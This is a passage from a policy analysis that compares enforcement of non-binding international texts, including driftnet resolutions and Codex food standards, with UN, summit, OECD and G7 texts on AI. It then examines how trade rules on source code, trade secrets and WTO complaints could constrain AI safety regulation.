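Japan announced in November 1991 that it would stop high-seas driftnet fishing by the end of 1992, almost a year before Congress passed the 1992 Enforcement Act. The Act usually gets credit for ending the fishery, but it can't have caused Japan's decision, though the older threat of import bans may have. Taiwan is better evidence for the power of the American market. It had not been a UN member since 1971 and so had no vote on the Assembly's resolutions, yet it also ended the fishery on time.

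Stopping driftnet fishing was also affordable, because crews could catch squid with lights and hooked lines instead, and governments helped retire boats. The squid fleets mattered to particular ports but were a tiny part of the Japanese economy.

### What remains of driftnet fishing

The legal high-seas driftnet fishery in the North Pacific ended with the 1992 season. Some illegal boats remain, but few enough that coast guards can chase them one at a time. In June 2018, for example, the US Coast Guard stopped the Run Da, a Chinese boat carrying about 80 tons of salmon and a net several miles long. A Chinese officer was travelling on the American ship under an agreement between the two countries, and China took custody of the boat.

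Enforcement was harder when the offender was an ally. Italian boats kept catching swordfish in the Mediterranean with illegally long nets, but the Commerce Department did not identify Italy as a violator. The Humane Society, an American animal welfare organisation, sued, and in 1996 the US Court of International Trade ordered the department to do so. Italy then agreed to a plan to convert its fleet. The European Union banned driftnets for tuna and swordfish from 2002, but in 2009 its Court of Justice found that Italy had failed to police the rules.

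The Act required the department to identify offenders, so private campaigners could go to court to make it do so. If Congress had only permitted the department to identify them, the Humane Society would have had little basis for a lawsuit.

Driftnets are also still used where the American market matters less. In 2021 Greenpeace found boats using them in the north-west Indian Ocean, years after the regional fisheries body banned large ones on the high seas.

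### Codex standards before and after 1995

The Codex Alimentarius Commission has written food standards since 1963. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and WHO run it jointly, and almost every country belongs. Its standards cover matters such as pesticide residues, additives and what a seller may call a product. Until 1995 a government could adopt, adapt or ignore a Codex standard with no consequence beyond inconvenience to traders.

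Two WTO agreements changed that, though the standards themselves stayed the same. The agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires governments to base their measures on international standards where these exist, and names Codex as the source for food safety. Besides the presumption in favour of governments that follow a standard, it requires a scientific justification from those that want stricter protection. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies a similar rule to other product requirements, such as labels. Its Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards "as a basis" for their technical regulations, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The article can also cover technical standards for AI products, because it applies beyond food.

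The sardines case depended on that sentence. In 1989 the European Community, now the European Union, ruled that only fish of the species *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly off Europe and North Africa, could be sold as preserved sardines. Peru's exporters canned a related fish from the Pacific, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard on canned sardines reserved the plain name for the European species but let sellers call about twenty others "X sardines", where X was a country, an area or a species. A Peruvian company could sell "Pacific sardines" under the standard, but the European rule barred it from using the word "sardines" at all.

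Peru complained to the WTO in 2001, with help from a Geneva centre that gives legal advice to poorer countries. The Appellate Body ruled in Peru's favour in September 2002.

The Europeans argued that their rule was not a technical regulation for Peru's fish, because it only set requirements for *Sardina pilchardus* products. The judges answered that a rule reserving a name for one species regulates all the species it excludes. The Europeans then objected that Codex had not adopted the standard by consensus. The judges held that the trade agreement did not require consensus, so a standard that a government had opposed could still be used against that government.

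The judges then considered what it means to use a standard "as a basis". The Europeans pointed out that both texts reserved the plain name for the European species. But the standard allowed other species to carry a qualified name, which the regulation forbade, and the judges thought a rule could not be based on a standard it contradicted.

Europe could still rely on the exception, and it argued that its consumers understood "sardines" to mean only the European fish, so a label such as "Pacific sardines" would mislead them. The panel had required Europe to prove this, but the Appellate Body shifted the burden to Peru, which made it a little easier for governments to depart from the standard. Peru still won, because the evidence did not show that consumers in most member states understood the word that way, and a label naming the fish's origin or species would tell them what they were buying.

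In 2003 the European Union changed its regulation to let other species be sold as sardines if the label also gives their scientific name. Peru accepted the change and never asked to retaliate. Peruvian tariffs would barely have hurt Europe. The European Union probably complied because the stakes were low and because it wants other countries to comply when it wins WTO cases.

Europe ignored the same Codex standard from 1989 until the ruling, and Peru could do nothing about it until 1995. Of these cases, this comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the standard's substance stayed the same while the consequence of ignoring it changed.

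### When a government pays the penalty

The same penalty failed in a dispute over beef. The European Community had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In July 1995, a few months after the WTO agreements took effect, Codex adopted residue limits for several of those hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The limits implied that small amounts were safe. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO and won in 1998, because Europe's ban was stricter than the standard and lacked an adequate scientific assessment of the risk.

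Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef because consumers disliked the meat and politicians preferred tariffs to lifting the ban. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to raise tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. Europe accepted them for a decade, then settled by giving untreated beef better access to its market.

The close vote was also a sign that giving a standard legal weight changes the body that writes it. Before 1995, a government that disliked a Codex draft could let it pass and ignore it. Afterwards it had reason to oppose the draft, because the standard could be used against it however it had voted. In 2012 Codex approved residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

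The WTO rules restrain only governments. A government may have to justify requirements stricter than Codex recommends, but it breaks no WTO rule by setting weaker ones. The rules helped Peruvian canners sell more fish under a more marketable name and American ranchers challenge a precautionary rule. A similar arrangement for a text on AI could leave developers as free as before and make it harder for a cautious government to regulate them.

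### The cases side by side

The driftnet and Codex texts had an effect when someone outside the regulated industry could impose a loss for ignoring them. Otherwise, compliance depended on each country's own law or on campaigners.

| Text | Addressee | Who could punish | What punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant formula code, 1981 | Governments and formula companies | Governments that had passed their own law, and boycotting customers | Fines or prosecution in some countries, lost sales | 146 countries with some law by 2024 but only 33 with a strong one; widespread breaches; sales doubled between 2005 and 2019 |
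| Driftnet resolutions, 1989 and 1991 | Governments of fishing countries | The United States | Closed ports and bans on fish imports | Legal high-seas fishery ended by the deadline; some illegal fishing |
| Codex standards before 1995 | Governments | Nobody | None | Governments could ignore them, as Europe did with sardines |
| Codex standards after 1995 | Governments | Other WTO members | Tariffs authorised after a ruling | Europe changed its sardine rule but kept its hormone ban |

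The pattern suggests that compliance is associated with outside penalties. The evidence is stronger for the two comparisons where fewer other things varied: the Codex sardine standard before and after 1995, and Taiwan, which followed a resolution of a body it didn't belong to. It is weaker for the comparison between infant formula and driftnet fishing, because those cases differ in almost every way that might matter.

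Formula companies sell to millions of families in nearly every country, and a sales representative's visit to a clinic leaves little trace. Three governments controlled almost all the North Pacific driftnet boats, which patrol aircraft could spot. Driftnet crews had another way to catch squid, whereas the Code asks companies to give up promotion that helps sell a $55 billion product. Any of these differences could explain why the driftnet text did better than the Code, even if both had carried the same penalty.

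In these cases, the texts backed by penalties were also the ones the United States supported. It opposed the formula code and put pressure on countries that applied it, while American fishermen wanted driftnets gone. One could as easily conclude that non-binding texts succeed when the country with the biggest market agrees with them. Other cases might have penalties without American support, or the reverse.

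These three well-known cases are also not a representative sample. People remember the driftnet resolutions because they worked, and the formula code because it became a long public fight. The table omits the many resolutions that governments followed quietly without any threat, or ignored despite one. The hormone dispute shows that a real and costly penalty can fail, so a larger collection would probably show a weaker link between threats and compliance.

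A few governments have authority over nearly all frontier developers, as they did over the driftnet fleets. But outsiders see little of the developers' testing, as with formula promotion. A law that threatened a developer with the loss of a large market would therefore need something like the observers that the three fishing fleets had to accept in 1989, before anyone had set a date for them to stop driftnet fishing.

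## What governments' resolutions and guidelines on AI ask, and who can enforce them

Governments have adopted about ten non-binding texts on AI since 2019. Unlike the driftnet moratorium, none is backed by an import ban, and only a few address developers directly. They could still affect a developer if a government wrote their recommendations into a law or a contract, or if customers and investors used them to judge the company. Either way, much depends on how precisely the texts describe what a developer should do and whether outsiders can check that it has done so.

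### The General Assembly's resolutions of 2024

The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's first on AI in general. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, and more than 120 other countries backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution covers only non-military systems.

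Paragraph 6 of the UN General Assembly's resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) comes closest to addressing a developer's decision to release a system. It encourages governments to promote safe AI by, among other things, encouraging measures "that promote innovation" for testing systems and reducing their risks before deployment. For this to affect a release, a government would have to choose to pass the encouragement on, and a developer would have to choose to follow it. Governments need act only "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities, so a ministry could refuse to recommend a test that it thought would slow its companies down too much and still be following the resolution.

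The same paragraph covers investment in security, ways for outsiders to report flaws and incidents, and disclosure of how companies manage risk. Much of this overlaps with what companies had promised the White House eight months earlier.

Paragraph 5 is worded more strongly. The Assembly calls on governments and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that can't operate within human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. These stakeholders could include companies. But the paragraph covers using a system, not training one, and the Assembly appointed nobody to decide which risks are undue.

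In paragraph 9 the Assembly encourages companies to obey the laws that already apply to them and to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a non-binding standard from 2011, companies should look for the harm they do and put it right. The Assembly asked UN agencies, but not governments or companies, to report on progress.

China sponsored a second resolution in July 2024, on helping developing countries gain access to AI. 140 countries supported it, according to *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* in the Russian business daily Ведомости.

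### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024.

The panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. One developer could therefore have two of its staff on the panel, though they would have to disclose their employer. The panel publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" and draw on existing research. It has no right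 to see a company's unpublished test results, so a developer could find a dangerous capability in a model and not tell the panel.

In the resolution, the Assembly asks almost nothing of companies except money. It encourages the private sector, governments and foundations to make voluntary contributions, for example to pay for travel by participants from developing countries. Donors must make their contributions public. The Assembly gave no new budget to the body that assesses AI, so developers may still end up helping to fund the assessment of their own technology.

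Governments had adopted the resolution by consensus, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". The panel, however, may not prescribe anything. Ukraine questioned the independence of the expert nominated by Russia, who it believed helped to manage a large state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish the procedure.

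The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a blog post by three legal scholars. They read the statements that delegations submitted and found little common ground. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China didn't mention human rights in their statements. Delegations also said little about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. They repeatedly raised access to the technology, and the three scholars think the Dialogue could produce real commitments there, though a commitment to spread AI more widely wouldn't require any developer to delay its work.

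Each Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, which governments don't negotiate. After the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs must seek governments' agreement on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. This would be the first negotiated text on AI governance from the process, nearly two years after it began. It will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

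### The vote of 24 November 2026

Russia then proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters and includes every member state, approved it on 24 November, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions according to Russian reports and 47 according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Those in favour included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

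The draft has 13 paragraphs. Its supporters affirmed the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI, called for technology transfer to poorer countries, and warned against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the state outlet Sputnik that the draft appealed to countries that wanted a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations" (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026).

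Most of the objections concerned procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had started. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also complained mainly about procedure. The United States argued that the draft favoured particular technologies. It probably meant open-source models, since РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) lists too much attention to open source among the complaints that Russia tried to address during the talks. Critics had also accused the draft of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the second Dialogue.

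The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December. The same governments vote there, so the result should be similar unless some of them change their minds.

Little of this argument was about safety. Countries without frontier developers wanted a share of the technology, and countries with them, apart from China, mostly voted against. Neither camp proposed that developers test for longer.

### The summit declarations

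At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that companies building the most powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encouraged those companies to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and acknowledged that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They set no date or threshold, and the companies didn't sign the declaration.

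The summit did lead to some practical work. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, which tests models that developers agree to share with it. The governments also commissioned an international review of the evidence on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Testing a model before release can influence the release decision much more directly than a declaration can, but an institute needs the developer's consent to do it.

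At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union adopted a leaders' declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. About 60 countries signed the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025, which called for accessible, trustworthy and sustainable AI but made no specific requests of frontier developers. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. In New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration that focused on spreading the benefits of AI and favoured voluntary measures led by industry. Developers at the summit separately promised to share aggregate data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages.

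The New Delhi declaration had about three times as many backers as Bletchley's, but its backers asked less of frontier developers. The organisers had invited more countries, which accounts for some of the growth, but weaker demands also make signatures easier to collect. The companies' promise at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by a fixed date was more exact than anything the governments wrote at these meetings.

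### The OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts

The OECD's AI Principles date from 2019, and nearly 50 governments now adhere to them. Unlike most UN texts, they describe what "AI actors", including developers, should do. Under the principles, AI systems should be robust and safe throughout their life cycle, and a 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or switch off a system that risks causing undue harm. Governments compare their AI policies through the OECD, but nobody examines individual companies.

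All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. The governments agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that they themselves should assess the ethical impact of AI systems. They report to UNESCO every few years on what they have done, and UNESCO offers them a questionnaire for judging how ready they are to carry out the recommendation. Both procedures are for governments, so they reach a developer only if its own government involves it.

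The Group of Seven published an eleven-point code of conduct in October 2023 for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. Of all these texts, it most resembles the infant formula code, because governments wrote it for companies to follow. Under the code, companies should test models before and after release, publish what the models can and can't do, and protect model weights. They also shouldn't build or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety or human rights, though the code doesn't define "substantial".

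In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify and reduce risks, protect their systems, organise oversight, label AI-made content and spend on safety research. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Many of the other participants were Japanese technology firms or small companies that don't train frontier models.

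The common format makes companies easier to compare, which should raise *q*, the accuracy of outsiders' judgements. But the questions are about policies and practices, so a reader can learn that a company tests its models before release but not whether a test has ever delayed a release.

### What the texts contain about competition

| Text | Wording on commerce or competition |
|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 and 2024 | Governments should adapt their rules to encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI" |
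| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Governments should ensure competitive markets and prevent abuse of dominant positions |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Regulation should be "pro-innovation and proportionate" |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Companies should guard against insider threats as they guard their most valuable trade secrets |
| Resolution 78/265, 2024 | Governments should enable "fair competition in the artificial intelligence marketplace" |
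| Paris statement, 2025 | Innovation should thrive while governments avoid "market concentration" |
| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | None, though companies appear as possible donors |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Secure and trustworthy AI helps to maximise economic benefits |
| Russian draft, 2026 | A few companies and states should not monopolise AI |

The governments that mention competition in these passages treat it as something to protect or increase. None of the passages deals with the pressure to release a model before a rival does.

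More competition could make that pressure worse. In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, with full enmity and *μ* = 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. But that model describes teams racing to build one decisive system, whereas the 2024 resolution mentions small businesses and entrepreneurs, most of whom would build products such as clinic software on other companies' models. Concentration also has dangers, since a company with no rivals may keep its customers even after a scandal. The texts don't distinguish between more users of frontier models and more companies racing to train them, and only the second gives developers more to lose by waiting.

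### The one complaint procedure that reaches companies

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, first adopted in 1976, are recommendations from about 50 governments to companies that operate in or from their countries. Under the Guidelines, companies should look for harm connected with their business, prevent or reduce it, and account for how they do so. A 2023 revision applied this more clearly to new technology, and its commentary refers to the OECD's AI Principles. The Guidelines don't bind companies, but the governments must set up national contact points, which are offices that promote the Guidelines and handle complaints against companies.

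A complaint goes through these steps:

1. A union, a campaign group or anyone else with a legitimate interest submits it, normally in the country where the problem arose. If that country hasn't joined the Guidelines, the complaint goes to the company's home country.
2. The contact point decides whether it deserves a closer look.
3. If so, the contact point offers to mediate, and the company may refuse.
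4. The contact point publishes a statement, with recommendations if the two sides didn't agree. In some countries it also decides whether the company followed the Guidelines.

Contact points have received more than 600 complaints since 2000, mostly about labour, human rights and the environment. In a case involving software, Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point in 2013 that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. About two years later the contact point reported that it could not confirm the sale, but that the company's approach to human rights fell short of the Guidelines. It recommended improvements but could not require them.

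Governments can attach penalties to non-binding guidelines. In 2015 the Canadian contact point reported that the mining company China Gold had refused to discuss a complaint about a mine in Tibet, and Canada withdrew its diplomatic support for the company's business abroad. Canada had a little legal leverage because it already controlled something the company might want.

No contact point is known to have ruled on a frontier developer's decision to train or release a model. A complainant would have to show harm, or a real prospect of it, when most of the evidence is in the developer's files. For most frontier developers, the home contact point is in the US State Department, which by long practice offers mediation but doesn't decide whether a company broke the Guidelines. Someone harmed in France or Brazil could complain there instead, and that contact point might be more willing to decide.

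The Guidelines could also make it harder for developers to show restraint. Their competition chapter lists agreements between competitors to restrict output among the practices companies should avoid. Two developers that agreed to delay their models might face a complaint for colluding, even if each would have been right to delay alone.

### Why little of this reaches a release decision

In the example from the first section, the developer skipped a month of testing that would have cost it $50 million, because cutting the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point was worth only $10 million to it. A resolution or guideline could reverse that decision by convincing the developer that testing cuts the risk by more than five points, by leading it to expect to bear more than $5 billion of the harm, or by bringing the cost of the delay below $10 million.

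A scientific panel might change the developer's estimate of the risk, but it relies on published research, and the developer's managers have usually seen more than that. It would most influence companies that hadn't looked for a danger at all. A critical statement from a contact point could increase the harm a company expects to bear, though hardly by $4 billion unless courts or large customers relied on it. Delay would cost less only if rivals waited too, and no government has asked for that in any of these texts.

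Vague wording further weakens the pressure on companies. If a company ignores a responsibility to test "appropriately", journalists have no clear breach to report. By contrast, the driftnet resolutions and the Seoul promise each had a date that outsiders could check.

The United States is the government best placed to attach penalties to these texts, and the least willing. Its import bans made the driftnet moratorium effective, and it hosts most frontier developers. It led the work on resolution 78/265 under one president and voted against the panel under the next. It also voted against a resolution on military AI, a subject outside the scope of the other texts, after supporting a version of it in 2024. It warned of a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Association links this position to claims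 by technology executives that even mild international controls threaten their work. If executives believe this, they expect such texts to have some effect, but they may also object simply because it takes little effort.

Other governments could act without the United States. The European Union, Japan or India could require a company to publish a G7 report before it bids for public contracts. This would take the government little effort, and a developer that wanted the contract would have to answer the report's questions, though nobody would be checking the answers yet.

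### The case for panels and dialogues

Supporters of the UN process think governments need a shared account of the facts before they can agree on rules, and they don't expect a two-day conference to restrain anyone. Guterres called the UN's scientific panel on AI "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). When the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue, the European Union's speaker expected them to build "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

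The best precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has no power to prescribe what governments do. The UN's weather and environment agencies set it up in 1988. It published its first assessment in 1990 and contributed to the climate convention that governments signed in 1992. In 2025, the International Court of Justice relied on the panel's reports as the best available science in its opinion on states' legal duties on climate change.

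The AI panel lacks some of the climate panel's advantages. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, but much of what matters about a frontier model is known only to its developer. Governments also approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. This is slow and makes the wording cautious, but a government that has approved a finding can't easily dismiss it later. The AI panel's members write their report without such approval, which should make it quicker and blunter but also easier for governments to disown. Emissions also kept rising for decades after the climate convention, so agreement on the facts wasn't enough to make governments act on them.

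Governments already had an expert review of AI risks from the Bletchley process. The UN panel mostly adds legitimacy, because 117 governments voted for its members and many of them had no seat at Bletchley. That could matter a good deal to a later coalition like the one that won the Doha Declaration, whose members would want evidence that didn't come only from the countries that own the technology. The panel won't affect the models that companies release in the meantime.

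The panel could become more useful without a new treaty if developers gave it their unpublished results in confidence. OpenAI has given outside assessors access, so secrecy doesn't always rule out sharing. The resolution doesn't prevent the panel from asking for these results, but companies would have no duty to provide them.

### What would show an effect on companies

The G7 framework offers the best chance of finding out whether a voluntary code changes what companies do, because some companies report under it and others don't. The code asks for a programme to detect insider threats. By the end of 2024, shortly before reporting began, only one of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had published evidence of such a programme. If most reporting companies had one by 2027, confirmed by outside assessors, and similar companies that don't report still had none, that would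 suggest the code had changed something, although companies that choose to report may be the more careful ones. The evidence would be better if each company's programme began soon after it joined, and if practices the code doesn't mention hadn't improved at the same pace.

However, an insider-threat programme also protects a company's own secrets, so a developer might adopt one anyway. A delayed release would be more convincing. For instance, a developer might postpone a model because a government customer had written the G7 code into its contract and the required tests weren't finished. Or, after a contact point criticised its testing, a developer might hold back its next model until it had done the tests, with no lawsuit or accident to explain the change.

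A company's files could also settle whether these texts influence its decisions. If an auditor found that staff had cited the panel's report in the meeting where they decided to keep testing, and that the planned release date moved afterwards, the report would have influenced the decision. If several developers' files mentioned these texts only in public relations material, it would be hard to argue that the texts had affected their decisions.

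## Trade rules that limit AI regulation, and whether a declaration could change them

The Doha Declaration helped health ministries because they feared that TRIPS stopped them from buying cheaper medicines. A similar declaration could help an AI regulator only if a trade rule obstructs something the regulator wants to do, such as testing a model before release, sending in auditors or reading a developer's code. Several rules might do so, though most contain exceptions that a careful regulator could use.

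### Clauses on source code

Software companies have long feared that foreign governments would demand their source code, the instructions that programmers write, and pass it to local rivals. Negotiators have responded with clauses such as Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. The article begins, "No Party shall require the transfer of, or access to, a source code". It bars a government from demanding the code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person of another member country.

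The main exception, in the second paragraph, allows a regulator or court to obtain the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it guards against unauthorised disclosure. The agreement also has general exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect life or health, and a broad exception for national security.

Many safety tests wouldn't involve the clause, because an examiner can ask a model thousands of dangerous questions through the developer's interface without seeing any code. It is less clear whether the clause covers access to model weights. No programmer writes them, but the agreement defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps for solving a problem, and a developer could argue that the weights contain an algorithm.

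The hardest case is a rule requiring every developer to submit its training code before release. The regulator would argue that the exception applies because each examination concerns a specific model. The developer would answer that the exception is meant for individual inquiries, not for a routine condition of sale. No panel has ruled on this.

The clause also protects only foreign companies. The United States can demand code from OpenAI or Anthropic without breaching it, but Canada and Mexico would have to rely on an exception. The trans-Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP), which includes Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, has a narrower clause that covers mass-market software but not software used for critical infrastructure. The United States isn't a member, so that clause doesn't protect software owned by an American parent company.

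The 2020 agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom has a more useful exception. It allows regulators to require source code under laws that protect the safety of users online, again with safeguards against disclosure. A declaration could borrow this agreed wording, though it covers online users and not, for example, a hospital that someone attacks with an AI model.

### Trade secrets, products and services

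Article 39 of TRIPS requires governments to let companies protect secret information from people who obtain or use it dishonestly. It doesn't give a company the right to keep secrets from a regulator. A government would probably not be in breach if an inspector read a developer's files under a safety law and kept them confidential, but it might be if the inspector published the model's weights.

Confidentiality can also cover outside experts. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests using non-disclosure agreements to give trusted auditors access while protecting trade secrets. It also proposes disclosure in phases, starting with information such as a system's objectives and data sources and requiring more if these reveal problems. Phased disclosure would suit the USMCA clause well because a regulator could require general documents from every developer and demand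 code only from one whose documents raised a concern. That demand would be much easier to defend as a specific investigation.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to goods, including those that contain AI, such as a car or a medical scanner. Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as human safety or national security. A government must also base its regulation on relevant international standards, as Europe had to with the Codex standard on sardines. If a safety regulation follows such a standard, it is presumed under Article 2.5 not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. An international standard for testing frontier models could therefore protect a government that adopted it in a trade dispute.

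A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers is probably a service, so the WTO's agreement on services would apply. Its exceptions also cover measures needed to protect life, health, public morals or public order. When Antigua challenged American laws against internet gambling, the Appellate Body accepted in 2005 that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and order. The United States still lost in part, because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. By analogy, a government that tested foreign models but exempted domestic ones would have a weak defence.

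About 80 WTO members also settled a newer text on electronic commerce in July 2024. It covers matters such as electronic signatures and spam, but has no clause on source code. The United States had pushed for one, but withdrew its support in October 2023 to leave room for its own debates on regulating technology. That withdrawal is the clearest sign that a government took the conflict seriously. The text needs consensus to enter the WTO's rulebook, and India has long objected to agreements that only some members negotiated.

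### Complaints without a breach

A WTO member normally complains that another member has broken a rule, but in a non-violation complaint it argues that another member's lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected. Suppose a country promises low tariffs on imported steel and then heavily subsidises its own steelmakers. It has kept its promise, but foreign exporters gain little from it. If an exporting country wins a complaint, the subsidising country need not withdraw the subsidy, but it must negotiate an adjustment, such as compensation.

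This idea is much harder to apply to TRIPS, which sets minimum standards of protection and doesn't guarantee market access. Article 64 therefore suspended such complaints for five years, and ministers then kept renewing the suspension. They failed to renew it at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, which ended on 30 March 2026.

The United States and Switzerland have long held that these complaints become available automatically once the suspension ends, according to an April 2026 policy brief from the South Centre. Most members, including the European Union, Japan and Canada, think ministers must first agree by consensus on how such complaints would work, which they have never done. The South Centre agrees with the majority, but warns that the political promise not to file complaints is gone and that uncertainty may discourage poorer countries from taking lawful measures in the public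 interest.

A safety rule could attract such a complaint. If a government required developers to show confidential training records to outside auditors, the developers' home country might accept that the rule complied with Article 39 but still claim that its companies had expected more secrecy. A panel would first have to decide whether it could hear the claim. The losing side could then appeal to a tribunal that no longer functions, so a final ruling is unlikely. The complaint would mainly worry officials in the government that made the rule.

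The lapse could also hurt AI developers. Kilic (2026), in *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose*, written just before the conference, notes that companies defend training on copyrighted books and web pages under exceptions such as America's fair use doctrine. A foreign government could now try to challenge those exceptions without proving that they breach TRIPS. Kilic also explains that developing countries, which wanted the suspension, had traded it for one the United States wanted on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. Both lapsed in Yaoundé. India and several other developing countries opposed extending the customs suspension because they wanted the revenue.

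### What trade agreements contain about AI

China and Mauritius were the first to mention AI in a trade agreement, in 2019, according to IPS's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025). Such clauses are still rare. By October 2025, 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision, according to a WTO figure cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet*. The article found 18 agreements since 2020 that provide for AI to some extent, mostly through promises to cooperate or make an effort.

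Studies that report far more AI clauses are counting rules on data, customs duties and intellectual property that affect AI companies. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) examined 16 agreements among 50 countries for rules on five subjects, which include privacy and cross-border data transfers but not the safety of AI systems. It scored each agreement out of 75 for how prominent and how binding its rules were. The average was 30 and the median 40.

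| Count | What it covers | Number | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Policy Press | Agreements since 2020 that provide for AI itself | 18 | Mostly best efforts |
| Khorana and Mahate | Agreements with data rules relevant to AI | 16 | Firm duties in USMCA and CPTPP, softer wording in several Asian agreements |
| Sisto and van der Marel | Provisions on customs, data, standards and intellectual property | 537 in 137 agreements | 60% binding |

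The last row comes from Sisto and van der Marel's *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a study by ECIPE, a Brussels trade policy think tank. They tested whether non-binding provisions increase trade. They classified each provision by its wording, so "shall" usually made it binding and "shall endeavour" did not. They then compared the number of these provisions in each agreement with trade between the partners in industries where an above-median share of European firms used AI. Their statistical model allowed for shocks to each exporter and importer in each year, and for the existing trend in trade between each pair of countries.

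Binding provisions were associated with about 13% more trade in those industries, and non-binding ones with about 12%. Non-binding provisions seemed to work best on data flows and newer issues such as compatible standards, while binding ones worked best on customs duties and data protection. Provisions on intellectual property, which cover source code and trade secrets, had no significant effect, whether binding or not.

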